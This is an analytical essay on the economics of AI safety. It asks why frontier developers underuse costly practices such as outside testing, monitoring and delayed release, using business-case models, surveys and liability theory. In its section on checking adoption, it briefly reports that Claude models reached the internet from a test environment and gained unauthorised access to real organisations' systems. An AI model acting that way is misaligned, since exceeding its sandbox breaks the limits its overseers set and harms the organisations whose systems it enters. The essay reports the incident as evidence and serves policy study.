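# Why AI firms underuse costly safety practices that have a recognised business case

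## What a business case for safety is, and why low uptake is a puzzle

Companies that build advanced AI can make it safer in many ways that cost money. They can test a model for another month before they sell it, pay outsiders to attack it, monitor how customers use it, or hold back a product whose risks they cannot yet control. People who want companies to do more of this often add that it is profitable. In a foreword to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by 96 experts, Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, wrote that "safety brings trust" and that without safety there would be no adoption. Yet companies, including ones that make the same argument, adopt many of these measures slowly, in part or not at all.

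The reasons may differ between companies. A company that would lose money on a safety measure needs a different remedy from one that would profit from it but cannot organise the work.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Compute used to test the current model is unavailable for training the next one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, compute and talent. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing about 3.5-fold a year.

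A costly safety practice reduces the risk of harm but uses the firm's money, staff, compute or time, or lowers its revenue. One example is holding a finished model for a month of further tests, since the firm forgoes a month of sales and may lose customers to a rival. Publishing a list of forbidden uses hardly counts because it costs next to nothing.

Many of the most expensive promises are in safety frameworks, the published rules in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that Bengio and colleagues describe, covers biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs security controls and safeguards. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI is to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Twelve companies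 published or updated a framework in 2025.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a decision, so the decision-maker leaves it out. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make sexual images of others without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, which may not appear in the developer's accounts at all.

### Business case, economic case, social case

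Health-care researchers faced a similar problem. Hospitals and insurers knew of better ways to manage several common illnesses but stood to lose money by using them. Leatherman, Berwick and colleagues (2003), in *The Business Case for Quality*, studied four kinds of improvement: managing expensive drugs, managing diabetes, helping smokers quit, and workplace wellness programmes. For each, they asked what providers, purchasers and employers, patients, and society put in and got back. To answer, they had to distinguish three claims.

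A business case exists if the organisation that invests gets a financial return within a reasonable time, at a reasonable discount rate (the rate at which later money counts for less). The return may be profit, a smaller loss or an avoided cost. The full definition, quoted in *Demonstrating the Business Case for Quality in Medicaid*, also counts benefits to the organisation's functioning and survival, if the investor believes they will arrive within a reasonable time. That addition matters for AI, where many of the claimed returns are indirect, and it makes a business case easy to claim and hard to disprove.

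*Realizing and Allocating Savings From Improving Health Care Quality and Efficiency* (Fox, 2010) distinguishes business, economic and social cases. An economic case exists if discounted financial benefits exceed discounted costs, whoever receives the benefits. A social case exists if the patient or society gains in health and productivity, regardless of cost.

The first two differ in whose money goes into the same sum. Let a practice cost the firm cₜ in year t and bring it bₜ, let r be the discount rate, and let T be the last year the firm cares about. The firm has a business case when

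Σ (bₜ − cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ > 0, summed over t = 0, 1, …, T.

For the economic case, replace bₜ and cₜ with everyone's benefits and costs, and let T run as long as the effects do. A practice can then pass the wider test and fail the narrower one for two reasons: the gains go to other people, or they come too late. (The reverse also happens, when a firm profits by shifting costs onto others.)

Diabetes care illustrates both reasons. Two health plans, in Minneapolis and Buffalo, tried to control patients' blood sugar and prevent later complications by giving doctors treatment guidelines, screening patients and sending them reminders. The Commonwealth Fund (2003), which funded the study, reported that one plan projected a net benefit of $75 a patient over ten years. Start-up costs were high, however, and savings would exceed costs by about $1,500 a patient in the tenth year alone. If the two figures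 were calculated on the same basis, the plan would still have had a net loss of about $1,425 a patient after nine years. Even if no patients had left by then, the plan would have needed about 95 of every 100 to stay for the tenth year to break even. When a patient switches insurers, society still benefits from the earlier care, but the later savings go to the new insurer rather than the plan that paid for that care.

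A provider that cuts costs can also end up being paid less. Fox recounts a later project on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, in which Leatherman and other colleagues found that savings would come mainly from measures with a short-term return. They warned that managed-care organisations would be wary even of these, because the state might cut the fixed sum it paid per patient once costs fell. The Center for Health Care Strategies was more optimistic. It argued that the interests of the state and the insurers could be aligned, and built tools for calculating the return.

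The comparison with AI is imperfect, because American insurers and public programmes often pay hospitals the same for good care as for bad, whereas an AI developer's customers can stop buying. But in both industries, the benefits of safety can arrive late and go to someone other than the organisation that paid for it. When a developer prevents a fraud or a cyberattack on a stranger, the stranger benefits, perhaps years later, and pays the developer nothing. Evidence that AI safety is worth its cost to the world therefore supports the economic case, but doesn't show whether the developer has any commercial reason to pay for it.

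### What safety is supposed to earn

Advocates of the business case usually point to five benefits. Each has a cost on the other side of the ledger.

| Claimed benefit | How it would reach the firm | Cost to set against it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer trust | Customers buy more and hand over more important work | Sales lost while a model waits for tests |
| Fewer incidents | Less spending on repairs, refunds and emergency withdrawals | Staff and compute for monitoring, and slower service |
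| Lower liability | Fewer and smaller payouts to people harmed | Legal work, record-keeping, and disclosure of methods the firm would rather keep secret |
| Easier regulation | Practices already in place when a law demands them | Paying early for what the law may never require |
| Recruitment | Researchers who care about safety join and stay | Salaries and research time that could have gone into products |

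Trust is the clearest commercial reason to invest in safety. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. A developer that settles those worries should sell more agents. But this argument covers only the safety that customers want for themselves. A bank will pay for an agent that attackers cannot hijack with hidden instructions, but it has much less reason to pay extra because the same model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

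The liability argument looks weaker. A developer saves on damages only if courts would otherwise have made it pay. Bengio says AI harms are hard to trace to whoever is responsible, because developers struggle to explain why a model acted as it did and often treat training data and operating procedures as trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues add that model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. Secrecy thus lowers the return on safety, because a firm that prevents a harm might never have had to pay for it.

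The regulatory benefit of a safety practice changes once the law requires it. California's SB 53 already sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and by December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's code of practice, which helps developers comply with its AI Act. A firm gains little credit for reporting serious incidents when it has to report them anyway, though one that built its reporting system early may find compliance easier than its rivals do. How much each of the five benefits is worth in practice has to be measured, and it can differ between two practices in the same company.

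### The puzzle

Bengio describes competing incentives for AI developers. Training a leading model has a high one-time cost, but serving each additional user costs very little. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, cost an estimated $40 million to train, while each query probably cost a few cents. Such a market tends towards "winner takes all", in which the leader quickly captures most of the customers and the runner-up is badly placed. A developer therefore has a strong incentive to test less if doing so lets it take the lead. But releasing risky models may damage its reputation and its users' trust, and over a long enough period that could give it stronger reasons to invest in safety than the short-term pressure suggests.

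The evidence for the first half came largely from economic theory and other industries. Early commercial airlines, for instance, had expensive aircraft and thin margins, and sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares competitive. Bengio noted in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The second half has even less support, since it is a statement of what could happen.

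A year later Bengio and colleagues treated the pressure to underinvest as a market failure. Firms have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace, and a firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. This edition also covers trust, but in a wider sense, since misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI in general. For the business case, this means that some of the trust that safety brings is an externality, because a company's rivals bear part of the loss if its accident puts the public off AI as a whole and share the gain if its care reassures the public.

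Firms can underuse a safety practice only if an effective one exists, and for some hazards there is almost no effective practice to use. The Singapore Consensus reports that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities. But it also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Its plainest example is child safety, where the science is comparatively mature but protection is held back by too little standardisation and adoption, and by safeguards that are too easy to remove. The listed contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

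Even if a firm could have prevented an incident, doing so might have cost more than it saved. The Singapore Consensus establishes a gap between what the field knows how to do and what developers do. Here, "adoption gap" means something narrower, the difference between the practices a firm accepts as worthwhile and those it carries out. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on this gap is lacking, with no good account yet of how far companies meet their voluntary commitments or what obstacles stop them.

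### Five possible answers

Suppose a developer has promised outside testers four weeks with every new model before release and said this is good for its business, but appears not to be giving them that time.

The company may never have used the practice as claimed. It may count a few days with an early version as "outside testing", or it may have promised four weeks only for models above some threshold. Until an observer knows what access the testers get, they can't be sure there is anything to explain.

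Perhaps the testers do get less than four weeks, and the company has worked out that giving them the full four would not be profitable. Customers may not notice the difference, and the harms that the testers would catch may affect people who are not customers. In that case, the public statement about good business was mistaken, or true only of the economic case.

The practice could also be profitable but too difficult for the company to carry out. Outside testing requires a secure way to give testers access, someone with the authority to schedule it, and engineers who are free to act on the findings. Firms in every industry fail to adopt profitable practices for reasons like these, which need not have anything to do with safety.

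Or the company may be able to organise the testing, but the people who want it lose the argument. If managers earn bonuses and promotions by shipping products, a four-week delay hurts an identifiable manager, while nobody gets credit for an accident that the testing prevented.

Finally, the commercial harm from a delay may depend on how close rivals are. A four-week delay for testing matters much more when the nearest competitor is ten days behind than when it is a year behind. A company with a close rival might gladly accept a rule that made every developer wait, but still refuse to wait alone. The same rule would not help a company that has no secure way to give testers access.

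More than one answer can be true at once, and one can cause another. For example, a rival's approaching launch shortens the time a company will wait for a return (T in the sum above), so a practice that would pay for itself over five years may not do so within one.

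## Checking what firms have adopted

Announcing a safety practice costs a company almost nothing, so an announcement is weak evidence that the company has changed anything internally. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited six weeks of public comment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI. The code may lead to expensive changes later, but counting it as a working practice now would overstate what the company does.

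Four questions help to tell adoption from announcement:

- Did the firm spend money, staff time or compute on the practice?
- Did it give up any revenue?
- Has the rule ever changed a decision?
- Can anyone outside the firm confirm the answers?

Suppose again that a developer has promised outside testers four weeks with every new model. Signs that it had spent money on this would include a contract with the testers, engineers who set up their access, and compute set aside for the tests. But a firm can pay for something and not use it. Anthropic had paid to keep transcripts of its model evaluations, but its search of about 141,000 of them came only after its rival OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to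 real organisations' systems.

Lost revenue is harder to fake, but four weeks of testing cost the developer sales only if the model was ready to sell on the first day. If its engineers needed those weeks anyway to finish the product, the launch shows little about how the company would behave under pressure. Refusing a customer is clearer evidence. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract.

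An observer could check whether testing changed a decision by looking for a launch that the company postponed, or a safeguard that it added, because of what the testers found. Some rules have not yet had a chance to change a decision. For example, a rule about models that can help design pathogens has no effect until the company has such a model. For these rules, an observer could ask who would be able to enforce them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

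The testers know how long they had and what they could see, but their contract may forbid them from telling anyone. An observer can then rely only on the company's account.

### Policies that stay on paper

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why organisations keep policies they don't follow. Regulators, funders and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain rules and offices, so it sets them up to gain legitimacy. But following the rules closely would often get in the way of the work, so the organisation "decouples" its formal policy from its practice. It keeps the policy, lets staff carry on much as before, and avoids inspections that would expose the difference.

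Decoupling, or publishing a safety practice without following it, weakens the business case for real adoption. If customers and officials can't tell whether a firm follows the practices it publishes, the firm earns most of the trust just by publishing them, and following them mainly adds cost.

A company can sincerely adopt a policy that its staff don't follow. Ohio State University's *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?* reports that managers needed more than high-level principles to decide what to do in particular cases, because the principles are open to interpretation and can conflict. One manager tried to turn human-rights principles into questions for software developers to ask themselves, and gave up after 34 pages. A programmer with a deadline will probably ignore a policy like that.

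The usual reply is that principles adopted for show can bind a firm later. Journalists can quote them back at the company, and so can staff who joined partly because of them. They can also gain legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The threat of a fine could make a company keep its promises, but it also gives the company a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

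### What start-ups gave up

*Ethical AI development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) is the most direct test of whether firms give anything up for their AI principles. The researchers contacted 3,790 AI start-ups around the world and received 225 responses between January and March 2021. Of the 160 firms in the paper's main table, 93 had a set of ethical AI principles. Of those 93, 37 said the principles had led them to turn down business, 33 to stop using some of their training data, and 10 to dismiss an employee.

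These are about 40%, 35% and 11% of the firms with principles. More than half had done at least one of these things, and some had done more than one. Refusing a customer can hurt a company with a handful of staff, so these numbers make it hard to believe that AI principles are only for show. But a large minority had done none of these things. Some of those firms may have ignored their principles, while others may never have met a customer they ought to refuse.

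The response rate was only 6%, and founders who care about ethics were probably more willing to answer. Bessen and colleagues corrected for differences in age and location between firms that did and did not answer, but this correction cannot remove a difference in how much the founders care. They also concede that a firm might have dropped the data or dismissed the employee anyway. A count of refusals also does not measure how much the refused business was worth.

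Surveyed start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles, and 15 points more likely to have dropped training data. Those with experience of GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped data. The large companies may have demanded good conduct in return for their data, in which case following the principles made commercial sense. Or careful start-ups may have found such partners more easily. The survey was taken at a single time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

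### Surveys of larger companies

Surveys of established businesses mostly cover firms that use AI rather than build frontier models. The older surveys are dated, but one asked about cost unusually directly. In 2023, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked 1,240 respondents, all from organisations with revenue of at least $100 million, how far their organisation was prepared to lose revenue or bear higher costs for responsible AI. The *Review*'s article *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* reports that fewer than half thought their company was ready to invest adequately.

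The newest figures suggest that policies have spread faster than working practices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey of business leaders outside China, run with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, but average maturity rose only from 2 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that a firm is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. Among the 8% of organisations that reported an AI incident, the share that rated their response "excellent" dropped from 28% to 18%. This group is small, and firms may also have become more honest as incidents grew more frequent.

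The same leaders said which risks they considered relevant and which they were actively reducing. The gap is small for inaccurate answers, which 74% considered relevant and 71% were reducing. It is wider for unintended actions by AI systems (44% and 29%) and for risks to national security (12% and 6%). This pattern is consistent with firms acting on a business case, because inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, but firms may also know less about how to prevent the other harms.

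In the survey, 59% of respondents said gaps in knowledge and training held them back, and 48% cited a shortage of money or other resources. Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives, but that figure may be too low because many business leaders would be reluctant to blame themselves. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 22% expected to spend $50 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $50 million is about 0.17% of revenue.

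### Pledges by frontier developers

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against them, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

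Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their defences secret. Some signatories also train few models of their own and may have little to protect. The score is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can confirm the practice than of how much a company spends on it.

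At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish safety frameworks, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework is among the cheapest safety measures a developer can take, so expense alone is unlikely to explain why eight companies hadn't done it.

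Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unreasonable standard isn't the only reason for the low scores. Most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its own rule.

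These scores rate what companies have written, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The Future of Life Institute tries to assess conduct more directly. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read company documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, covering 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that it struggles to tell a secretive company from a careless one. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, so a company's grade can change between editions even if its practices don't.

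The companies' answers to the institute's questionnaire are more useful than the grades for checking a particular practice. Five of the nine companies replied. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI said that outsiders had tested their latest model before release, and Z.ai said that none had. OpenAI and Meta gave testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters. None of these three reported giving testers direct access to the weights. Only two answers were recorded for the longest continuous access given to any tester. Both were "more than two weeks", although the options included "more than three" and "more than five". The developer that promised four weeks would exceed both if it kept that promise.

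Some answers show that "outside testing" can be more limited than the term suggests. OpenAI said its outside tests finished after many teams in the company had started using the model. Google DeepMind made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release but did not mention them in the summary it published with the model. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and Google DeepMind has the final say over what its own reports include about the tests. This control does not necessarily distort the findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a report after OpenAI reviewed it and said the review had not changed the report's conclusions.

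In the questionnaire, companies also reported how much of their safety framework was in operation. Google DeepMind said all of it was, Anthropic and Meta said most of it was, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. Ranking the companies by these answers would be a mistake, because a company that promised less than the others can still rank first by doing everything it promised.

The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. If a company rewrites a rule before it has to follow it, the rule has no effect on the company's decisions.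 But a company may also revise a rule because it has learnt that the old one was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a retreat when a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them.

Anthropic gave up a military contract over one set of limits but also loosened its pledge to pause. An overall grade averages such choices together, so anyone diagnosing why a firm underuses safety practices has to examine each practice separately.

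### Publications and staff

Some researchers count what companies produce instead of relying on what they promise. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) covers more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles from 2010 to 2022, written at firms with at least one AI patent or at 100 leading American universities. The researchers used a trained classifier, keywords and a language model to identify work on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Of the firms that published any AI research, 34.5% had published some of this kind. Leading firms produced much less of it than conventional AI research, though a few matched elite universities.

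The study then searched 32 million citations from patents to scientific papers to see whether this research reached products. AI patents rarely cited it. That fits the idea of decoupling, with one team publishing on ethics while another builds the product. But patents are a poor record of safety work. A company can respond to a paper by adding a filter, cancelling a feature or deciding not to sell a product, all without patenting anything. The articles also end in 2022, before most of today's frontier models existed, and the sample is broad, so few of its firms build such models.

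*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer estimate for the leading developers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It counts 383 papers on safety and reliability from the companies and 795 from the universities. These make up 15% to 18% of the companies' papers and 12% to 13% of the universities', depending on whether the published totals already include the safety work. The two groups differ more in topic, as corporate work increasingly concentrates on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial advice. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies do little of this research because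 it can damage a product's sales or bring in regulators.

Safety's share of a company's publications can also fall while the amount of safety work rises. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. Its author acknowledges that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams started to publish more. He also warns that a post on a company's front page is different from an entry in an index of papers. Neither the post nor the larger studies can count safety work that companies don't publish.

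Safety headcounts would be a closer measure of what firms spend, but companies rarely publish them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff were on their safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, and Z.ai reported more than ten people. Even a full count would depend on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who builds monitoring into a product may sit outside the safety team, and a safety researcher may spend most of the week making the product more reliable for customers. A headcount also doesn't show whether the team gets the compute it needs or whether anyone acts on its findings.

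### Uptake in late 2026

The table below lists practices roughly in order of cost, cheapest first. Entries without a named source come from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ends in June 2026.

| Practice | Main cost to the firm | Known uptake | Can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Staff time | Five of the nine companies assessed | Yes, by reading it |
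| Outside testing before release | Staff, compute and some delay | Four of the five companies that answered | Partly, if testers are free to speak |
| Monitoring the firm's own AI agents | Compute and staff | OpenAI says it covers all standard internal coding agents | Hardly |
| Finishing outside tests before wide internal use | Slower work by the firm's own staff | OpenAI did not; one other company said it did | Hardly |
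| Protecting model weights | Money and slower research | Five of 16 companies had published some evidence by the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Hardly, since details help thieves |
| Refusing a customer | Revenue | Anthropic, with the Pentagon; 37 of 93 start-ups with principles in 2021 (Bessen and colleagues) | Sometimes, if the dispute becomes public |
| Holding back a finished model | Revenue and position against rivals | Anthropic, with Mythos; four leading developers have weakened pledges to pause | The date, but seldom the reason |
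| Giving outsiders deep, lasting access | Secrecy, staff and security risk | Anthropic and OpenAI promised a first step in September 2026 (*Who Can Say No?*) | Yes, once evaluators are at work and free to speak |

Mythos, an Anthropic model, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The Future of Life Institute cites it as an example of systems that companies judged too consequential to release without firm restrictions. Anthropic did not release Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public until June 2026. The delay looks costly, but measuring the cost would require knowing what Anthropic could have earned from a general release and whether it had enough compute to serve the extra customers.

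Uptake tends to fall as the cost rises, as one would expect if firms weigh costs against returns. But several of the poorly documented practices are also hard to see from outside, so a firm would gain little trust by adopting them, and an observer might miss them if it did. For instance, finishing outside tests before wide internal use need not delay a launch if the company starts the tests early enough. This practice could appear rare because staff would have to wait, because firms get little public credit for it, or because few companies answered the question.

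The promises made in September 2026 will be easier to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Observers can ask how many evaluators have this access, which internal systems they can open, and whether they may publish without the company's approval. If evaluators find a serious problem shortly before a launch, observers can judge from the launch date whether the access can change a decision.

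## Estimating what a practice costs and returns to the firm

A company that has not adopted a safety practice may have calculated that the practice loses money. Outsiders who want to check this have to estimate the costs and returns without seeing the company's books, but a rough estimate is often enough. If a practice costs about $50 million a year and could save the company at most $20 million, outsiders don't need exact figures to see why its managers rejected it.

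### What to count as a cost

Direct spending is the easiest cost to find, though it may be the smallest part of the total cost. For the developer that promised outside testers four weeks with every new model, it includes the testers' fee, secure equipment for them to work on, and the pay of anyone hired to support them.

Moving engineers already on the payroll to safety work costs the company the value of what they would otherwise have built. This opportunity cost can be far higher than their salaries. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026. Moving 100 people to safety work would not cost it $660 million a year, since much of that revenue comes from models that already exist. But a manager who loses ten good engineers to a safety project will still see their lost work as a cost, even though the wage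 bill stays the same.

Compute works the same way. Chips can't serve customers while they are running safety tests, though the firm loses little if they would otherwise have been idle.

Safety practices can also lose the firm sales. Some losses come from refusing a customer, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Others are harder to see, such as when a filter meant to stop people making pathogens also blocks a biology student's homework. The student may move to another chatbot without telling anyone why.

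It is easy to overestimate what a practice costs. If testing delays a launch by a month, the lost sales already include what the chips would have earned by serving the new model, so adding the rental value of those chips counts the same money twice. Including work that the company would have done anyway also inflates the estimate.

### Why delay is expensive

A new model earns the most while it is better than the alternatives, which may be for only a few months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings in $1 billion in its first month and that its revenue then falls by 20% each month as rivals catch up. Over a year it earns about $4.7 billion. If the company launches a month late and its rivals keep to their own schedules, it loses the $1 billion from the first month. That is about 21% of the year's revenue, although the delay is only 8% of the year.

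If the company instead has no close rivals, and its sales would follow the same path whenever it launched, a month's delay only postpones the money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that costs the company about $37 million. The same month of testing costs 27 times as much in the first case as in the second.

Revenue lost during a delay overstates lost profit, because the company also saves the cost of serving the customers it would have had. But customers who sign up with a rival during the delay may stay there for years.

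The cost of a safety practice can vary widely, as Anthropic's history shows. Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in summer 2022, but Dario Amodei chose to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since Anthropic had about 50 staff and nobody knows whether Claude would have caused the same excitement.

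The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was much shorter. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned Amodei shortly before the launch that people might use the model to make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were preparing launches and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

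In hindsight, the company gained nothing by giving up a week of sales, but it could not have known that beforehand. The return on a test is the chance that it finds something, multiplied by the loss the company then avoids, so a test can be worth paying for even if it usually finds nothing.

### Spending against the firm's own losses

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a firm should spend to protect information from attackers. The same reasoning applies to any safety practice that makes a loss less likely.

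Let v be the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra, L the firm's loss if a breach happens, and S(z) the probability that remains after it spends z. The firm chooses z to make its net gain as large as possible:

[v − S(z)] × L − z.

Each extra dollar spent on a safety practice reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. The expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size.

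A hypothetical firm has an expected loss of $40 million. Spending $10 million halves the risk, spending $20 million cuts it to a third, and so on.

| Spending ($ million) | Expected loss that remains ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 48.0 |

From its own point of view, the firm does best by spending $10 million and accepting half the risk, though an outsider who saw that it could have reduced the risk much further might call it careless.

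Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for S(z), and for both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The first family is S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how quickly spending reduces risk. For this family, the best amount is at most (β / (β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss. This limit is 25% when β is 1, as in the table, and approaches 1/e as β grows.

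The 37% is a maximum, and the right amount is often lower. If the firm in the table had an expected loss of $10 million or less, even the first dollar it spent would reduce that loss by no more than a dollar, so it should spend nothing. The maximum also doesn't hold for every possible function. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that a firm could need to spend up to 50% under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, and almost 100% if he relaxed them slightly.

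For AI, the exact percentage matters less than the definition of L, which covers only the firm's own losses. Suppose the breach in the table would also cost third parties an expected $120 million. The best amount to spend would be $30 million if everyone's losses were counted, but the firm still does best by spending $10 million.

Using the model also requires numbers that a company may not have. A developer can count how often attackers hijack its agents and how much a new filter reduces this, but it has no such counts for estimating how much a month of testing lowers the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

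### Losses greater than the firm's worth

Even a company that is liable for all the harm it causes can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 article by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, explains that someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do treats the harm as if it were only as large as those assets. They therefore take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity.

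In another invented example, a disaster that would cause $5 trillion of harm has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. A safety practice that costs $50 million a year would halve that chance. The developer is worth $400 billion and would lose all of it in the disaster.

- Society's yearly gain: ½ × 1/10,000 × $5 trillion = $250 million.
- The firm's yearly gain: ½ × 1/10,000 × $400 billion = $20 million.

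After the $50 million cost, the practice leaves the world $200 million better off but the firm $30 million worse off. It therefore has an economic case but no business case, as defined at the start.

If the disaster would do $50 trillion of harm, society's gain rises to $2.5 billion a year, but the firm's gain is still $20 million. A practice that makes the disaster smaller can be worth even less to the firm. For example, an emergency system that limited the damage to $1 trillion would save society an expected $400 million a year, but the firm would gain nothing, because $1 trillion of damage would still bankrupt it.

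A more valuable company has more to lose. In this example, the practice would break even for a firm worth $1 trillion. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News. A firm of that size would gain $65 million and should pay for the practice, but it would still ignore most of the $250 million.

Those sums assume that the firm would certainly lose everything in a disaster. If there were only a one-in-four chance that anyone would trace the disaster to the firm, and it would otherwise lose nothing, its gain would fall from $20 million to $5 million.

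The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the firm must pay however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts accepted the $50 million practice as reasonable care, adopting it would remove the firm's entire expected payout of $40 million a year, instead of half. That saving is still too small to justify the cost, but a firm worth $500 billion would break even, compared with $1 trillion under strict liability. Shavell likewise found that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to take care.

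Amodei favours a version of this rule. In passages that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. The example shows one reason he may be right.

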